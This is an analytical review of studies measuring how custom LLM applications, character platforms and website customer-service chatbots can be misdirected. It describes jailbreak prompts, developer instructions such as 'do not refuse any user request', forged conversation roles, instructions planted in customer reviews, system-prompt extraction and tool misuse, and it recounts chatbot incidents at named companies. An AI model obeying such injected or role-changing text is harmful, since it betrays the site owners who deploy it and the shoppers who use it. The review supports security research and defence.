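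The researchers don't report how many topic checks failed, or how many of the 27 applications used each design. Their preference for fixed workflows and formats therefore rests on their reading of individual applications. The preference is still plausible, because users can't persuade the model to abandon its task if the workflow never passes it their free-form requests.

Not every product can use such designs. An IQ test works well as ten fixed questions, but a travel assistant has to accept messages its developer didn't anticipate. Developers may also choose not to add anything beyond a prompt. About 66% of the AgentBuilder applications whose settings the researchers analysed had no plugins, reference files or workflow, compared with 28% on Coze.

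An application that ignores harmless questions about other subjects isn't necessarily safe from deliberate misuse. On AgentBuilder, seven applications didn't answer the general-knowledge questions, but only two completed no malicious task under adversarial prompts, so at least five of the seven must have completed one. The same arithmetic gives at least four of the 16 on Poe and one of the four on Coze, or at least ten of the 27 altogether. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this overlap. One possible explanation is that the adversarial prompts got past topic checks that had blocked the simple questions.

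### Seventeen applications that needed no adversarial prompt

Of the 17 applications that completed malicious tasks on a plain request, 13 were on Coze and 4 were on Poe. None of the 99 applications on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder did so. Zhang and colleagues chose applications by popularity, so 8.54% is a fair estimate for heavily used applications on these platforms, though it combines rates of 26% on Coze, 8% on Poe and 0% on each of the other two. Hou and colleagues also used plain requests but tested only applications that already looked suspicious, so the 616 they found are a weaker basis for a rate.

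The researchers suspected that the developers' own instructions were the cause. Developers who write a system prompt telling the model never to refuse have in effect supplied part of an adversarial prompt themselves. They may have done so innocently, as a quick fix for base models that sometimes refuse harmless requests.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues built their own applications and gave them instructions such as "do not refuse any user request". These applications sometimes got around the base model's restrictions, so such instructions can have this effect. It is less certain that they explain the behavior of the 17 applications, because the researchers had collected system prompts only from AgentBuilder, which hosted none of the 17. The researchers present the explanation as an inference.

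The base models may also explain the difference between platforms. OpenAI's and Baidu's platforms each ran on the operator's own models, and both had no failures on plain requests. Coze and Poe let developers choose among models from several companies, and some of those models may have refused less often. Both explanations could be true, since a permissive instruction would do the most damage on a model with weak safety training. Separating the two effects would require testing several models, each with the same set of prompts.

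### Two ways to rank the platforms

Under adversarial prompts, 92% of applications on the GPT Store completed a malicious task, as did 94% on Coze, 96% on AgentBuilder and 76% on Poe. Poe did best by this measure, but Zhang and colleagues write that the GPT Store was the least affected, followed by Poe, AgentBuilder and Coze.

The researchers don't explain the ranking, but it makes sense if they based it on how many prompts worked on each application. They report that 60% of the custom GPTs (30 applications) failed against only one of the five adversarial prompts, the same one each time. The other 16 of the 46 that completed a malicious task may have failed against as many as all five. So prompts can have worked in at most 110 (44%) of the 250 pairings of a custom GPT with a prompt. On Poe, where 38 applications were affected, the maximum is 190 (76%). A custom GPT may therefore have been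 harder to misuse than an affected Poe application, even though more custom GPTs were affected.

The share of affected applications is the relevant figure for a determined attacker who can try everything, since that attacker needs only one prompt that works. For someone who has picked up one prompt from the internet, the chance of success depends on how many of the prompts work.

The GPT Store result also shows how much an any-success rate can depend on a single prompt. All 50 custom GPTs ran on the same base model, according to the researchers, so they tended to fail in the same way. If that model had refused the one prompt that worked on the 30, the GPT Store's rate would have been 32% instead of 92%. The overall figure would have dropped to 148 of 199 (74%), or lower if applications on other platforms also depended on that prompt. OpenAI could have caused such a drop with one update to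 its model, without any developer changing an application. A newly discovered prompt could also have raised the GPT Store's rate to 100%.

Some of Poe's apparent resistance to misuse may come from its image generators. Sixteen of its 50 applications couldn't answer general-knowledge questions, and a bot that turns every message into a picture can't write a phishing email either. It might draw something forbidden, but a text-only judge would miss it. Some of the 12 Poe applications that completed no malicious task may therefore have been unable to produce anything the judge could count, rather than having refused.

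### What the figure of 178 includes

Zhang and colleagues' abstract loosely describes the 178 applications as potentially affected and able to perform tasks from more than 15 scenarios "or be malicious". A reader could take this to mean that the 89.45% combines capability upgrades with jailbreaks, in which case many of the 178 might have done only harmless tasks, such as answering questions about the weather.

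In their slides, Zhang and colleagues define the 178 more exactly, as applications that executed at least one malicious task. The platform counts confirm this. On the GPT Store, 49 applications had a capability upgrade, compared with 46 that completed a malicious task. A count of applications with either outcome would therefore include at least 49 from the GPT Store, 47 from Coze, 47 from AgentBuilder and 38 from Poe. Those add up to 181, so the 178 can't be a combined count. The researchers also describe the 17 applications that needed no adversarial prompt as part of the 178, so the two numbers shouldn't be added.

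### When the tests took place

The researchers give dates for collecting the listings but not for the tests. They finished collecting on Poe on 16 September 2024 and on Coze and AgentBuilder on 29 September. For the GPT Store they used GPTZoo, a public dataset compiled by others. They date it to 13 April 2024 in one place and August 2024 in another. They probably ran the tests after collecting the listings, because at least one application had disappeared by the time of testing. They must have finished testing by 22 November 2025, when the first public version of the paper appeared. Most of the testing was probably done before the paper was accepted. The NDSS Symposium notified authors of acceptance on 2 July or 22 October 2025, depending on when they had submitted, according to its *Call for Artifacts*.

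They don't give the versions of the base models either. For each platform, they list only series names, such as GPT, Doubao or Claude. This makes the test hard to repeat, because a series can include models from different years with very different safety training. On Poe, which offered 19 models at the time, even the series behind a particular result is often unclear.

The figures therefore describe popular applications on models from roughly 2024 and 2025. The companies have since replaced many of those models, and the five adversarial prompts were based on techniques already available to the companies' safety teams. Repeating the tests with the same prompts might well find fewer failures today, while new techniques might find more. Zhang and colleagues reported their results to the platforms because they could not contact the developers directly and thought platform-wide measures would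 work better. When they published, they were still waiting for further discussions.

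## Whether applications behave worse than the model beneath them

If ChatGPT itself will write a phishing email, a travel assistant built on it probably will too, and the developer hasn't made anything worse. To measure what customisation adds, researchers have to send the same requests to applications and to general models. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) did this with custom GPTs. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) did it with services where users chat with invented characters. The applications failed more often in all three studies, by margins ranging from under 3 to 47 percentage points.

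| Study | Applications | Compared with | Applications failed | General models failed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 custom GPTs | GPT-4 | 70% of seven tests, on average | 43% (3 of 7) | 27 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 688 custom GPTs | GPT-4 | 55.5% of prompt sets | 52.6% | 2.9 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 688 custom GPTs | GPT-4o | 55.5% of prompt sets | 52.9% | 2.6 |
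| Wei and colleagues | About 3,200 characters | Ten general models | 65.1% of questions | 17.7% | 47.4 |

The smallest gap comes from the best-matched comparison, in which Rodriguez and colleagues tested each custom GPT and the models it had probably run on with the same prompts. The other two comparisons are less closely matched, so part of their gaps may come from differences between models rather than from anything developers did.

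### Seven tests on custom GPTs

Ogundoyin and colleagues drew a random 5% sample from Beetrove, a public dataset of 349,000 custom GPTs. Removing those no longer available left 14,904, the number given in their abstract, but they seem to have tested only about 4,648. Most of the sample was in the store's "Other" category or had no category, and the researchers took only 200 GPTs from each of these two groups. Their published counts fit the smaller total. For example, they report that 4,318 GPTs, or 92.90%, revealed their system prompts, and 4,318 is 92.90% of 4,648.

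The researchers sent each GPT one prompt for each of seven weaknesses and recorded whether it failed. They sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models. The table lists the results, including the categories with the lowest and highest failure rates.

| Weakness | Custom GPTs that failed | Lowest category | Highest category | General models that failed (of 8) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
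| Roleplay | 96.51% | Image generation, 90.62% | Programming, 98.70% | 4 | Failed |
| System prompt leakage | 92.90% | Image generation, 88.54% | Programming, 95.31% | 0 | Passed |
| Phishing | 91.22% | Lifestyle, 87.33% | Writing, 96.56% | 0 | Passed |
| Social engineering | 80.08% | Other, 53.50% | Productivity, 93.76% | 0 | Passed |
| Malware code | 69.47% | Image generation, 39.06% | Programming, 88.28% | 2 | Failed |
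| Reverse psychology | 51.38% | Lifestyle, 36.64% | No category, 62.00% | 4 | Passed |
| "Do Everything Now" persona | 5.98% | Education, 1.97% | Image generation, 19.27% | 1 | Failed |

A failure in this table is not always harmful. A leaked system prompt exposes the developer's work but doesn't help anyone commit fraud. An application could fail the persona test by agreeing to act without restrictions, even if it produced nothing dangerous.

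In the seven named categories, only 20 of 4,248 GPTs passed every test, while 105 failed all seven and another 1,332 failed six. If a GPT's result on one test had no bearing on its results on the others, we would expect fewer than one GPT to pass all seven at these failure rates, so some GPTs do resist consistently. Ogundoyin and colleagues credit protections added by the GPTs' builders, which is plausible, though most of the 20 could not be inspected.

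Popularity made little difference. The researchers ranked the GPTs in each category by a score that combined conversations (33% of the weight), number of reviews (27%), total stars (27%) and average rating (13%). They set the weights with a formula that favours measures on which GPTs differ most, then scored each GPT by how close it came to a hypothetical best GPT. Reviews largely count twice in this score, because total stars are the number of reviews multiplied by the average rating. A productivity GPT with only 300 conversations and five reviews ranked ninth out of 769.

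The researchers conclude that the less popular and middle-ranked GPTs were more vulnerable, but failure rates in the top and bottom 35% covered almost the same range. Depending on the test and category, they ran from 0.63% to 99.25% in the top 35% and from 1.87% to 98.19% in the bottom 35%.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also conclude that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than base models. The average failure rates support this. The eight general models failed only 11 of their 56 tests (20%), and even GPT-4, the worst of them, failed three of seven. But the researchers give only one pass or fail for each general model on each test, and they don't report repeating any tests. A model that writes the phishing email nine times out of ten would still pass if it happened to refuse when they asked.

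Scoring the general models this way in effect gives GPT-4 a failure rate of 100% on the tests it failed and 0% on those it passed, so the custom GPTs can differ only by doing better on the former and worse on the latter. Taken literally, the results mean that customisation stopped 94% of the custom GPTs from adopting a persona that GPT-4 adopted, yet made 91% of them write a phishing email that GPT-4 refused to write. It is hard to think of a change to a system prompt that would do both, let alone one that thousands of developers would make independently.

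The phishing rate was also high in every category, from cooking and fitness helpers to coding assistants. If the developers' instructions were responsible, the rate would probably vary more between categories. A cause shared by all the GPTs seems more likely, such as a difference between the model that served them and the one the researchers tested for comparison. The leakage result is also a poor comparison, because a model without a developer's prompt has none to reveal. The study therefore gives useful failure rates for custom GPTs, but only weak evidence that customisation raised them.

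### The same prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Rodriguez and colleagues tested custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's usage policies, on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. In late 2024 they searched the GPT Store for 15 keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and found 821 GPTs. They dropped 39 that had no description or returned errors, which left 782. A language model then wrote prompts to suit each GPT's description, and the researchers sent each GPT five of them.

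These were direct requests with no adversarial wording. The researchers had also tried deceptive prompts, but the three researchers who independently labelled the replies hardly agreed on which ones broke the rules. Their agreement score was 0.126 for deceptive prompts and 0.826 for direct ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A GPT counted as non-compliant if at least one reply broke the policy, so the results are any-success rates. Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) were non-compliant. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group, which the researchers tested on privacy. The keywords targeted subjects where violations were likely, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for the whole store. GPTracker's scan of the store found 0.27% of listings to be misused.

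An LLM judge scored the replies. On 40 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, it made one mistake, for an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 score of 0.975 (which reflects both false alarms and missed violations). This is a good result, but the test was small. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, about 12% of fully compliant GPTs would have at least one of their five replies flagged and appear non-compliant, which is more than the 7.4% reported for the cybersecurity group. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower on those GPTs, but false alarms could still account for much of the 7.4%.

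To see where the violations came from, the researchers sent the same prompts to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models. This worked for 688 of the 782 sets of prompts:

| Result for the same set of prompts | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT and general model both non-compliant | 348 | 348 |
| Both compliant | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom GPT non-compliant | 34 | 34 |
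| Only the general model non-compliant | 14 | 16 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets, compared with 362 for GPT-4 and 364 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 broke the same policy in 91% of the cases where a custom GPT did, so customisation mostly passed on failures that GPT-4 already had. It also seems to have raised the rate slightly. Only the custom GPT failed on 34 sets, while only GPT-4 failed on 14, and random variation between replies would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

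AskYourPDF Research Assistant, with over a million chats, is a typical case. It is meant to find scientific articles and answer questions about PDFs, yet it wrote a complete essay on climate change for a user who planned to submit it at university. Its stated purpose doesn't include writing students' essays, so this behavior probably comes from the base model.

The comparison is less informative for the romantic GPTs. OpenAI's policy forbade GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", and one affectionate reply doesn't show that an application is dedicated to that purpose. ChatGPT isn't a custom GPT, so it can't break this rule in the same sense, even if it plays a girlfriend when a user asks. A pass-or-fail score also misses differences of degree. Some romantic GPTs used far more emotional language than the general models did, and a few gave users links to other "AI girlfriends"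 outside the store, which can only have come from the developers.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported the violations to OpenAI, which asked them to submit a form for each GPT. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were no longer available.

### Characters on 16 platforms

The largest gap comes from AI character platforms such as character.ai and JanitorAI, where users write a personality and background for a character and publish it for others to chat with. Wei and colleagues tested 16 of the most visited platforms with 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a published safety test that covers 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy violations and illegal activities. They used the test's harder questions but added no adversarial wording.

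On each platform, the researchers chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing. Each group split the full set of questions among its characters, with 50 questions per character. An LLM judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 for safety, and the researchers counted a 3 or above as unsafe. They didn't count adult content against characters that were supposed to produce it.

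The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, at just under 39%. Every platform did worse than every general model, all of which stayed below 25%. The contrast was sharpest for unfair portrayals of groups and for false beliefs, where the general models almost never gave unsafe answers but the typical platform did about 60% of the time.

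Part of this gap may come from the procedure. Wei and colleagues asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters open with a fixed message. This gave a character two chances to say something unsafe. The researchers say they used the same method for the general models, but don't say explicitly that those models also answered twice.

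Conversations with characters usually last longer than one question. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten character models in conversations of up to seven turns. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so in the first reply. Tests with isolated questions therefore probably underestimate how often characters become unsafe, although the gap between characters and general models could widen or narrow in longer conversations.

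Wei and colleagues also compared characters on the same platform, which gives better evidence about customisation because those characters often share a model. The characters' safety differed more than chance would explain. The table shows how far some groups of characters were above or below their platform's average.

| Kind of character | Unsafe answers, relative to the platform's average |
|---|---|
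| Sex workers, villains, criminals and adult content creators | More than 15 points above |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points above |
| The user's enemy | 8 points above |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points above |
| The user's friend | 4 points below |
| Physically weak | 8 points below |
| Children | 10 points below |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points below |

A character's race made almost no difference to its unsafe rate, and male and female characters differed little. Popular characters had higher unsafe rates than the random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason not to adopt such measures.

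These are correlations, and many of the traits occur together. A villain is likely to be cruel and to dislike the user, so their effects can't simply be added up. Some unsafe answers are what the user wanted, since a story needs a convincing villain. The researchers accept this but object when a fictional criminal gives advice that would work in a real fraud.

The characters' personalities explain only part of the gap. Humble or optimistic characters were about 10 points below their platform's average. That would put them at roughly 55% on a typical platform, still three times the rate for general models. Most of the difference must therefore come from something the characters share, such as the platform's model, its standing instructions or roleplay itself.

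### Whether the applications ran on older or cheaper models

A platform that pays for millions of conversations has a good reason to choose a cheap model. If cheap or old models are less safe, applications could behave worse than general models even if customisation had no effect.

The general models in the comparison are partial evidence that a cheap or old model alone would probably not give a character platform a rate of 65%. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old open model, stayed below 25% like the rest, and Phi-4, also small, appears to have had the lowest rate of all ten.

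Retraining is a more likely cause. Many character platforms further train an existing model to stay in character and to permit sexual content. Earlier research has found that such training can weaken a model's safety in unrelated areas. If so, the platform made the model less safe, and this affects the characters that users write. Wei and colleagues didn't test the platforms' models without a character, so they can't separate the effect of retraining from that of roleplay.

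It is uncertain which OpenAI model the custom GPTs were running on. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked the GPTs. Of 114 that had failed all seven tests, 33 named GPT-4 and 81 named GPT-4-turbo, a faster version that wasn't among the eight general models in the comparison. A model's statement about its own version is weak evidence. The researchers also reason that these GPTs were created before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but OpenAI may have moved them to a newer model since. If they were running on GPT-4o, which failed only one of the seven tests, the gap would be 55 points instead of 27.

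This matters much less for Rodriguez and colleagues' result, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed on almost the same number of prompt sets. The gap is about 3 points whichever of the two a custom GPT used. The result is also consistent with the direct tests of 199 popular applications, where plain malicious requests worked only on the two platforms that offered models from several companies. But Rodriguez and colleagues' prompts mostly concerned essays, romance and privacy, so customisation could still have a larger effect on requests that general models usually refuse.

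In a more recent comparison, the gap between applications and general models depended heavily on which general model was used. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how the companion app Replika and three characters (a therapist, a friend and a bully) respond to users in crisis. It counted a trial as seriously harmful if the replies contained at least five warning signs. The four companions' rate of seriously harmful trials averaged 85%. Among general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had rates between 10% and 23%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 36%, and Grok 4.3 reached 82.5%. The companions' average was therefore 49 percentage points above Gemini's rate but only about 3 above Grok's.

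## Customer-service chatbots on ordinary websites

Many people who never open an app store for LLM applications still encounter one as a chatbot on a shop's website. Zhang and colleagues did not test such websites. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues studied more than 10,000 of them in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026). They found that the software behind many of these chatbots weakened the base model's defences. However, they tested unrelated tasks only on a laboratory copy, so nobody yet knows what share of chatbots on live websites would write code for a visitor.

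### Finding chatbots in a web archive

A small business can add a chatbot to its website with a plugin, meaning a website add-on rather than a ChatGPT plugin. The owner writes a system prompt and usually supplies some product information, and the plugin passes visitors' messages to a base model from a company such as OpenAI. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 of these plugins. Seven work only with WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and require the owner to have an account with a model provider. The other ten work on any website, and their makers deal with the model provider for a regular fee.

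Each plugin leaves recognisable text in a web page's code, which the researchers searched for in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The August 2024 archive covered 38.3 million domains, of which 10,417 (0.027%) used one of the 17 plugins. By April 2025 the number had risen by 68% to 17,474. Most of the sites are obscure, but 783 of those found in August 2024 were among the million most popular. The sites include those of local governments, universities and international airports.

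These counts leave out a large part of the market. Kaya and colleagues excluded the more expensive services sold to larger companies, such as Zendesk and Intercom, because they considered these services less prone to the weaknesses they were studying. Their search also couldn't find chatbots that companies had built themselves.

A site can also contain traces of a plugin without having a working chatbot. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 sites chosen at random from their list. Of these, 195 were still online, 180 still contained the plugin's code, 162 displayed a chatbot, and only 125 (62.5%) had one that answered. If that share held for the whole list, between 5,800 and 7,200 of the sites had working chatbots, allowing for sampling error.

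Only 39 of the 84 sampled WordPress sites (46%) had a working chatbot, compared with 86 of the 116 other sites (74%). The most common fault, found on 13 WordPress sites, was that the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota. Kaya and colleagues suggest that many owners lack the expertise or money to keep a chatbot running, and such owners are unlikely to watch for misuse.

### Conversation records and customer reviews

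A base model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role that marks it as the developer's system prompt, a visitor's message, a chatbot reply, or material from a tool such as web search. Model providers train their models to follow the system prompt when a visitor's message conflicts with it, a defence known as the instruction hierarchy. This defence depends on the plugin labelling every message correctly.

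Eight of the 17 plugins did not protect the conversation history, so a visitor with some technical skill could alter it and make the model treat the visitor's words as its own earlier replies. On seven of the eight, the visitor's words could also pass for the developer's instructions. A visitor can't do this by accident just by typing into the chat window. About 8,000 of the 10,417 sites used one of these eight plugins, and none of the eight showed the site owner any sign of such tampering. The study doesn't show how many of these sites anyone had tampered with.

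Fifteen of the plugins can automatically collect text from the owner's website, and they don't distinguish the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. Someone could therefore post a review containing instructions for the chatbot. Unlike the tampering described above, this might misdirect the chatbot in other shoppers' conversations, even long afterwards.

To see whether real shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot on the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed customer reviews or comments. The researchers posted nothing themselves, but asked the chatbots on those 36 shops about specific complaints. Thirteen replied with details from the reviews.

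With a sample of 100, the true share of exposed shops using this plugin could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The test probably missed some exposed shops, since the researchers asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers. Exposure means only that a malicious review could reach the model. The researchers tested separately, in the laboratory, whether the model would then obey it.

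### Asking 300 live chatbots for their instructions

Kaya and colleagues ran one misdirection test on live websites. They chose 300 sites at random from those using the most popular plugin and tried to get each site's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A simple request worked on 1% of the chatbots. When the researchers altered the conversation record, the success rate rose to 55% or 56%, depending on the role they used. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%) revealed their prompts.

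This is good evidence that the weakness could be exploited on real sites, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots can be put to out-of-scope or malicious use, since a chatbot that reveals its instructions may still refuse to write code. The 1% comes from a request with no adversarial wording, so it is also weak evidence of how often a persistent visitor would succeed. Ogundoyin and colleagues used a single message to get 92.90% of custom GPTs to reveal their prompts, though the applications, models and wording were all different.

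The researchers then read the 219 prompts and found that about 97% included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's job or its supplied information (an appendix gives 96%). Zhang and colleagues found some capability constraint in only 57% of the AgentBuilder prompts they surveyed.

The plugin's maker supplied templates that all contained a capability constraint, and most website owners used a template with few changes, so they hadn't necessarily thought harder about the matter. Of the prompts, 76% contained more than four-fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. The usual changes were to name the chatbot, add the company's address or adjust the tone. The plugin's maker had therefore written most of the capability constraints on these sites, and one revision of its templates could change the instructions for many new chatbots.

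The 97% is probably somewhat too high for websites in general. Kaya and colleagues counted a prompt as revealed only if the reply contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions. The 219 therefore exclude very short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant for our shop", which are the most likely to lack a constraint. The survey also covers only one plugin, and other plugins may offer looser templates or none.

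### Coding requests to a water-bottle salesman

For their main experiments, the researchers built their own chatbot that worked like the plugins. It acted as a sales agent for Nalgene water bottles and could consult 35 of the company's product pages. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

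The unrelated task was to write a short Python program, which all the models can do but a bottle seller has no reason to do. Along with the request, the researchers included a claim that the chatbot's role had changed. They put this claim in the visitor's own message, or disguised it as one of the chatbot's earlier replies or as an instruction from the developer. They could use the last method only with the five OpenAI models.

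The researchers also varied the system prompt. In the loose version, they told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent. In the strict version, they also forbade tasks unrelated to its role, and in a third version they added an explicit ban on coding to the strict prompt. They ran each combination ten times on each model.

The researchers also tested whether they could misuse the sales agent's tools. The agent could send a notice to one channel of the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The researchers tried to make it send a suspicious link to a channel that the whole company reads. The table shows each attempt's success rate, averaged over the models.

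| Task | System prompt | In the visitor's message (11 models) | Disguised as an earlier reply (11 models) | Disguised as the developer's instruction (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Writing code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Writing code | Strict, coding named | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misusing the tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misusing the tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
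| Misusing the tool | Strict, coding named | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the results for tasks like coding as 25–100% success where the roles were broken and 0–25% where they were kept. These ranges are rough, since the lowest average with broken roles is 15%. They also report about 20% success in the text for ordinary messages under the loose prompt, but the detailed results show 11 successes in 110 attempts, or 10%.

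All 11 of those successes came from Google's models, ten of them from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The eight OpenAI and Anthropic models never wrote the program in response to an ordinary message. The 10% therefore averages models that behaved in opposite ways, and estimating a rate for websites from it would require knowing which models they use. The researchers tried to find out by asking live chatbots for their training cutoff dates, but gave up on this method because many answered with dates from the website owner's documents. All 17 plugins support OpenAI's models, and some support nothing else, so the true average across websites for this request may well have been closer to zero.

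The study's headline figure is that tampering with the conversation record multiplied the success rate of misdirection by three to eight. A single multiple can mislead, as the table shows. Under the loose prompt, the success rate for coding rose about sixfold, from 10% to 59%, when the text was formatted as an earlier reply. Under the strict prompts, the rate started at zero, so no multiple can be calculated, even though a rise from 0% to 38% may matter more to a site owner.

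An ordinary message rarely worked here, whereas most of the popular store applications that Zhang and colleagues tested strayed widely from their purpose. Part of the reason is that those applications received many varied requests, some close to their normal work, while Kaya and colleagues tried one program. The water-bottle seller also had a clearly defined job, while some popular store applications are meant to help with almost anything.

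The wording may also have lowered the success rate. The researchers generated five versions of the text for each task and kept the one that did best on a few models, but the text claimed to have changed the chatbot's role, and some models may have learned to resist such claims. In smaller experiments with instructions hidden in web content, blunt commands sometimes worked about four times as well. The main experiments didn't test a polite coding request on its own, which a curious visitor would probably try first.

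It is also unclear whether the loose prompt told the chatbot to refuse unrelated questions. Kaya and colleagues describe it as lacking strict limits on unrelated tasks, but they based it on a template that tells the chatbot to refuse questions that aren't about the supplied information. That template accounted for 36% of the prompts they found. If the laboratory version left out that instruction, the top row of the table describes the few websites without one, and the rows below it are a better guide to the rest.

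### Where strict instructions failed

Strict system prompts helped against requests for code. They stopped every attempt made in an ordinary message, and explicitly forbidding coding cut the success rate of tampered conversations by more than half compared with the general ban. Strict prompts did not protect the Slack tool, where ordinary messages succeeded in 37% or 38% of attempts regardless of the prompt. Tampered conversations targeting the tool succeeded more often with the strict prompts than with the loose one.

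This is probably because the chatbot's tool has its own instructions. A rule against unrelated tasks doesn't obviously forbid sending a notice, because sending notices is part of the chatbot's job. The model would have to detect that the content and destination were wrong, and the default tool instructions gave it little help. When the researchers had a language model rewrite those instructions with explicit warnings, attacks succeeded 40–75% less often. The paper's reviewers noted that nobody had tested this defence against attackers who adapt to it.

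Results for the tool also depended heavily on the base model. Ordinary messages almost never worked on OpenAI's models and always worked on Google's. Anthropic's models resisted requests for code well but did worse than OpenAI's on the tool, so a site owner couldn't have used the coding results to pick the safest model for the tool.

Few of the websites had given their chatbots tools by the end of the study. The most popular plugin added support for tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with at least one enabled, out of roughly 7,600 sites using the plugin. The most common tools were web search and an appointment calendar. Forty-two chatbots had tools built by the site's own developers, and leaked descriptions suggested that some could look up orders or help recover passwords. Kaya and colleagues didn't try to misuse any tools on live sites, because that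 could have affected real customers.

Another experiment tested the malicious review, in which a fictional competitor posts a comment on the page for a Nalgene bottle and a shopper later asks the chatbot about that bottle. The attack succeeds if the chatbot searches the web for the rival brand and shows the shopper the results. When the software labelled the review as tool output, the least trusted role, the attack succeeded in 6–13% of attempts on average. When the software added the review to the system prompt, the average rose as high as 41%. Seven of the 17 plugins gave text from websites the same standing as the developer's instructions.

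### What the plugin makers fixed

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the unprotected conversation records in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the records to its own servers, where visitors can't alter them, and had issued stricter templates that expressly forbid coding. The researchers think the coding ban was probably a response to abuse that the plugin's users had reported. This is one of the few hints in the study that visitors were already using these chatbots for other work.

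The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' setups depended on being able to modify messages. It left the weakness in place but added a warning to the logs. The makers of the other six had not fixed theirs by the time of publication. As the market grew, the number of sites using these seven unrepaired plugins rose from about 3,800 in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025. The one repaired plugin was used on more sites than these seven combined.

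The researchers separately warned the two largest makers about customer reviews, and neither had acted. They built a tool that finds visitors' text on a web page so that the site's owner can keep it from the chatbot. The tool found this text on all ten shops they tried, with one false alarm, and cost about five cents a page.

### Incidents at named companies

The public mostly hears about misdirected chatbots through screenshots. These usually involve large companies whose chatbots the plugin study would have excluded, and the quality of the evidence varies widely between cases.

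Amazon's chatbot is the best independently confirmed example of a customer-service chatbot doing out-of-scope work. In early 2026, users posted examples of it writing a short program and giving a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that the magazine reproduced these examples. The article describes the chatbot as a customer-service bot but doesn't name it.

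In April 2026, Fast Company reported that researchers had got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals and to suggest ways for minors to buy alcohol. It also reported that the security company Lasso had found that Rufus would answer questions on almost any subject. If the report is accurate, Rufus did malicious tasks as well as out-of-scope ones. The article also repeats Reddit users' claims that they got past a keyword filter and reached the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, but these are weaker evidence because they rest on the users' own posts. The article doesn't include a comment from Amazon.

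The Conversation reports that in January 2024 a customer of the British parcel company DPD, frustrated that its chatbot couldn't find a missing parcel, asked it to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. The chatbot did both, and DPD disabled it shortly afterwards. DPD would be unlikely to do that over an invented conversation, so its reaction supports the customer's account. The customer needed no special technique, and the harm was embarrassment.

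The best-known American example is the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. In December 2023 a visitor told it to agree with everything he said and then got it to accept one dollar for a new Tahoe. PYMNTS reports in *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* that the dealership refused to honour the offer and took the chatbot down. The visitor changed how the chatbot did its job of selling cars, rather than giving it an out-of-scope task.

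The story of the Rednote translator comes from Zhang and colleagues. They didn't test the translator, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict the story.

Two widely shared claims from 2026 are in dispute. In March, a post appeared to show Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing code. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, told CIO that the image "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. She didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or how the company knew the image was fake.

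In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers had used Pepper for coding, that one of them had connected it to a programming tool, and that Chipotle then changed its system to prevent this. The article relies heavily on the developer who released that tool and quotes no response from Chipotle. Its account conflicts with Evans's broader statement that Pepper couldn't write code, but someone may still have faked the March image.

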